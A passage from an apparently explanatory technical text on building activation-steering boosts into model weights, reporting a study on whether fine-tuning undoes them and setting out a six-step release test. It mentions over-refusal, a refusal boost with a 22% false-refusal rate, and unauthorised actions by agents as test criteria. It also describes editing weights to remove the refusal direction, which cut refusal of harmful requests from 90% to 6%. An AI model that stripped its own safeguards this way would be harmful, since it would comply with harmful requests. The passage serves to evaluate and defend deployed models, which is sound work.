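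A developer can also combine the methods by writing a boost into the weights and letting others fine-tune the model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To make responses shorter, the researchers amplified the brevity direction *d* in each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

*W*′ = *W* + *a*(*dd*ᵀ*W*)

This multiplies whatever brevity signal is already there, unlike a bias that adds a fixed amount. For comparison, they edited other copies of the models to remove the refusal direction. They then trained all the weights further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward model, and measured how much of each edit's effect remained:

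preservation = (original − after training) / (original − after the edit)

A value of 1 means that the full effect remains, and 0 means that the behaviour has returned to its original level.

| | Brief answers, average tokens | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 107.8 | 90% |
| After the edit | 60.7 | 6% |
| After training on example answers | 68.6 | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 7% |

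On average, brevity kept 73% of its effect after training on examples and all of it after reinforcement learning. After training on examples, three models kept at least the full effect, while SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. Removing refusal kept 31% of its effect after training on examples and 98% after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves the effects better.

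The researchers think refusal returned because about 0.1% of the example answers were refusals, whereas few examples encouraged long-winded answers. This is plausible, but they did not vary the share of refusals to test it. In all these cases, further training reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights. The training had evidently restored the old behaviour in some other way, so a developer who finds the edit still in the weights can't assume it still works.

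### An acceptance test for a boosted model

Before testing, the engineer writes down the behaviour she wants to change and how much change she will accept in anything else. Deciding this afterwards makes it too easy to excuse a bad result. She tries a range of boosting strengths to choose one, then runs the tests in this order and stops at the first failure.

| Step | What to measure | What stops the release |
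|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target behaviour on new prompts, compared with a good prompt and a control vector | The boost works no better than either |
| 2 | Coherence, relevance and length on long, realistic tasks | Degenerate or off-topic replies |
| 3 | Harmful requests, both plain and as jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous | Compliance or false refusals may have risen beyond the limit |
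| 4 | Knowledge and multi-step problems, answer by answer | Too many correct answers become wrong |
| 5 | Sycophancy, initiative, political views and other easily disturbed behaviours | A change beyond the limit |
| 6 | Complete agent tasks in an isolated copy of the real environment | More unauthorised actions, or too few finished tasks |

The engineer first compares the boost with a prompt, because a boost that does worse than a prompt isn't worth testing further. If the boost is conditional, step 1 also includes a control that applies the boost at random times, and the engineer measures false alarms on ordinary traffic. The engineer tests refusal before skills because a boost can weaken refusal while exam scores stay the same.

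Step 3 needs more than one benchmark, since tests of harmful requests can give conflicting results for the same model. It also needs enough prompts to rule out a serious rise in compliance. If the model refuses all of *n* independent harmful requests, the upper 95% limit on its true rate of compliance is about 3/*n*. With 300 refusals out of 300, that limit is still about 1%. The engineer should block the release if the upper limit exceeds the rate she can accept, even when the measured rise is not statistically significant.

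Cho and colleagues also recommend a mandatory check on harmless requests before release. The refusal boost they recommend has a 22% rate of false refusals, so it would fail in most products.

In step 5, Ong and colleagues' forecasting method can suggest extra behaviours to check, but it misses too many large effects to replace the standard set. In step 6, the engineer counts refusals separately from tasks completed safely.

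She repeats the whole test after any further training, and whenever she changes the vector, strength, layer, boosted tokens, system prompt or detector threshold, or uses the model in another language. Compressing the weights to save memory may also disturb a boost, but *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* mentions this risk without testing it. If a retest fails, she switches the boost off, or returns to the unedited weights if she has built the boost in, until she finds a setting that passes.
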